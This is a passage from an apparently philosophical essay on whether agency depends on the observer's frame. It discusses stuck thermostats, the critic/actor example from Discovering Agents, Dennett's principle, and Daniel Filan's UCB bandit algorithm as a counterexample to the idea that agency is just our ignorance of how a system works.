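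The description fits two different devices. In one, the dial is stuck at 20, but the thermostat still senses the temperature and switches the heating on and off. In the other, the sensor is dead and the heating runs at a constant level that happens to produce 20 degrees in ordinary weather. If we open a window, the first device heats more, but the second does nothing to correct the drop in temperature. The first is broken only from its owner's point of view, and it has the goal of 20 degrees as much as any thermostat has a goal. The case seems to depend on the observer partly because the description leaves out how the device would respond to an open window.

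### From a choice to an arbitrary choice

Abel and colleagues also claim that the choice of frame is arbitrary, which is much stronger than claiming that a choice exists. A doctor taking a patient's temperature has to choose where to put the thermometer, and the armpit gives a lower reading than the mouth, but this doesn't make it arbitrary whether the patient has a fever.

Their specific claims are also weaker than their conclusion. They say that nearly all agents have many plausible boundaries, that the choice of causal variables sometimes determines whether a model contains an agent, and that many systems are adaptive in one frame but not in another. These claims don't show that the verdict on every system depends on the frame. If a rock fails one of the conditions in every reasonable frame, it isn't an agent in any of them.

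*Discovering Agents*, which Abel and colleagues cite in support, contains an example that counts against their view, because some frames in it are wrong even though more than one is acceptable. The example is a learning program with two parts, a critic that estimates how much reward each action will bring and an actor that uses those estimates to choose actions. A detailed model of the program contains two agents with different goals, while a coarser model contains one agent whose goal is reward. Kenton and colleagues consider both models accurate. But a third model, which treats the critic as an agent and the actor as a mechanism, wrongly implies that the program isn't trying to influence its reward.

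Abel and colleagues mention Dennett's principle as one way to choose a frame. It would favour the frame that predicts or explains best. If it works, the verdict still depends on a frame, but the choice of frame is no longer arbitrary.

*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) makes its verdicts relative to several choices, such as what counts as outside the system and how far ahead to look. It denies that this is "an arbitrary observer effect", because it compares systems only under the same choices. That is sensible, and it would let us rank the thermostat with the stuck dial above the one with the dead sensor. It gives less guidance when two sets of choices rank a pair of systems in opposite orders.

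*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) notes that verdicts based on the intentional stance may vary with the level of agency the observer assumes. It instead explains agency by a system's power to determine its own actions. But we must then work out which actions a system initiates, and the choice of causal variables affects the answer.

### Agency as a mechanical fact

Daniel Filan takes the view most opposed to frame-dependence, that agency is a mechanical fact about how a system works. A commenter on Filan's post about bottle caps argued that optimizers exist only in the minds of people who anthropomorphize things. The commenter compared bacteria with the bubbles in a pot of boiling water, which appear, grow, move along a gradient, split and vanish. Hardly anyone thinks bubbles are agents, and the commenter thought this was because we know how they work and can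 make more whenever we like. The commenter argued that bacteria and worms would also stop seeming like agents if we understood them equally well.

Filan replied with a counterexample, an algorithm called UCB (for "upper confidence bound"). It can choose between slot machines whose average payouts it doesn't know. Each time, it plays the machine with the highest value of

average payout so far + a bonus for uncertainty,

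where the bonus is larger for machines it has rarely tried. Filan can understand this algorithm completely and reproduce it at will, and it still seems to be optimizing. This is a convincing answer to the claim that agency is only a name for our ignorance.

The example also helps address frame-dependence. The program computes a score for each machine and plays the one with the highest score, whether or not anyone is watching and whether we draw the boundary around the program, the computer or the whole casino.

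They are easy to establish for UCB because the algorithm is short. MacDermott and colleagues agree that reverse-engineering a neural network might reveal which variables it is directed at in a way that holds up in new situations, which their own measure can't guarantee. In 2024 they considered such methods too immature to rely on, but hoped to apply MEG to a network's internal states as well as its behaviour.

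On Filan's view, people still have to decide what kinds of mechanism should count. The program that picks actions beginning with the letter A also computes a score and acts on it, so doing that isn't enough. But this is a decision about what we mean by a goal, and once we have made it, we can be wrong about whether a particular program has one.
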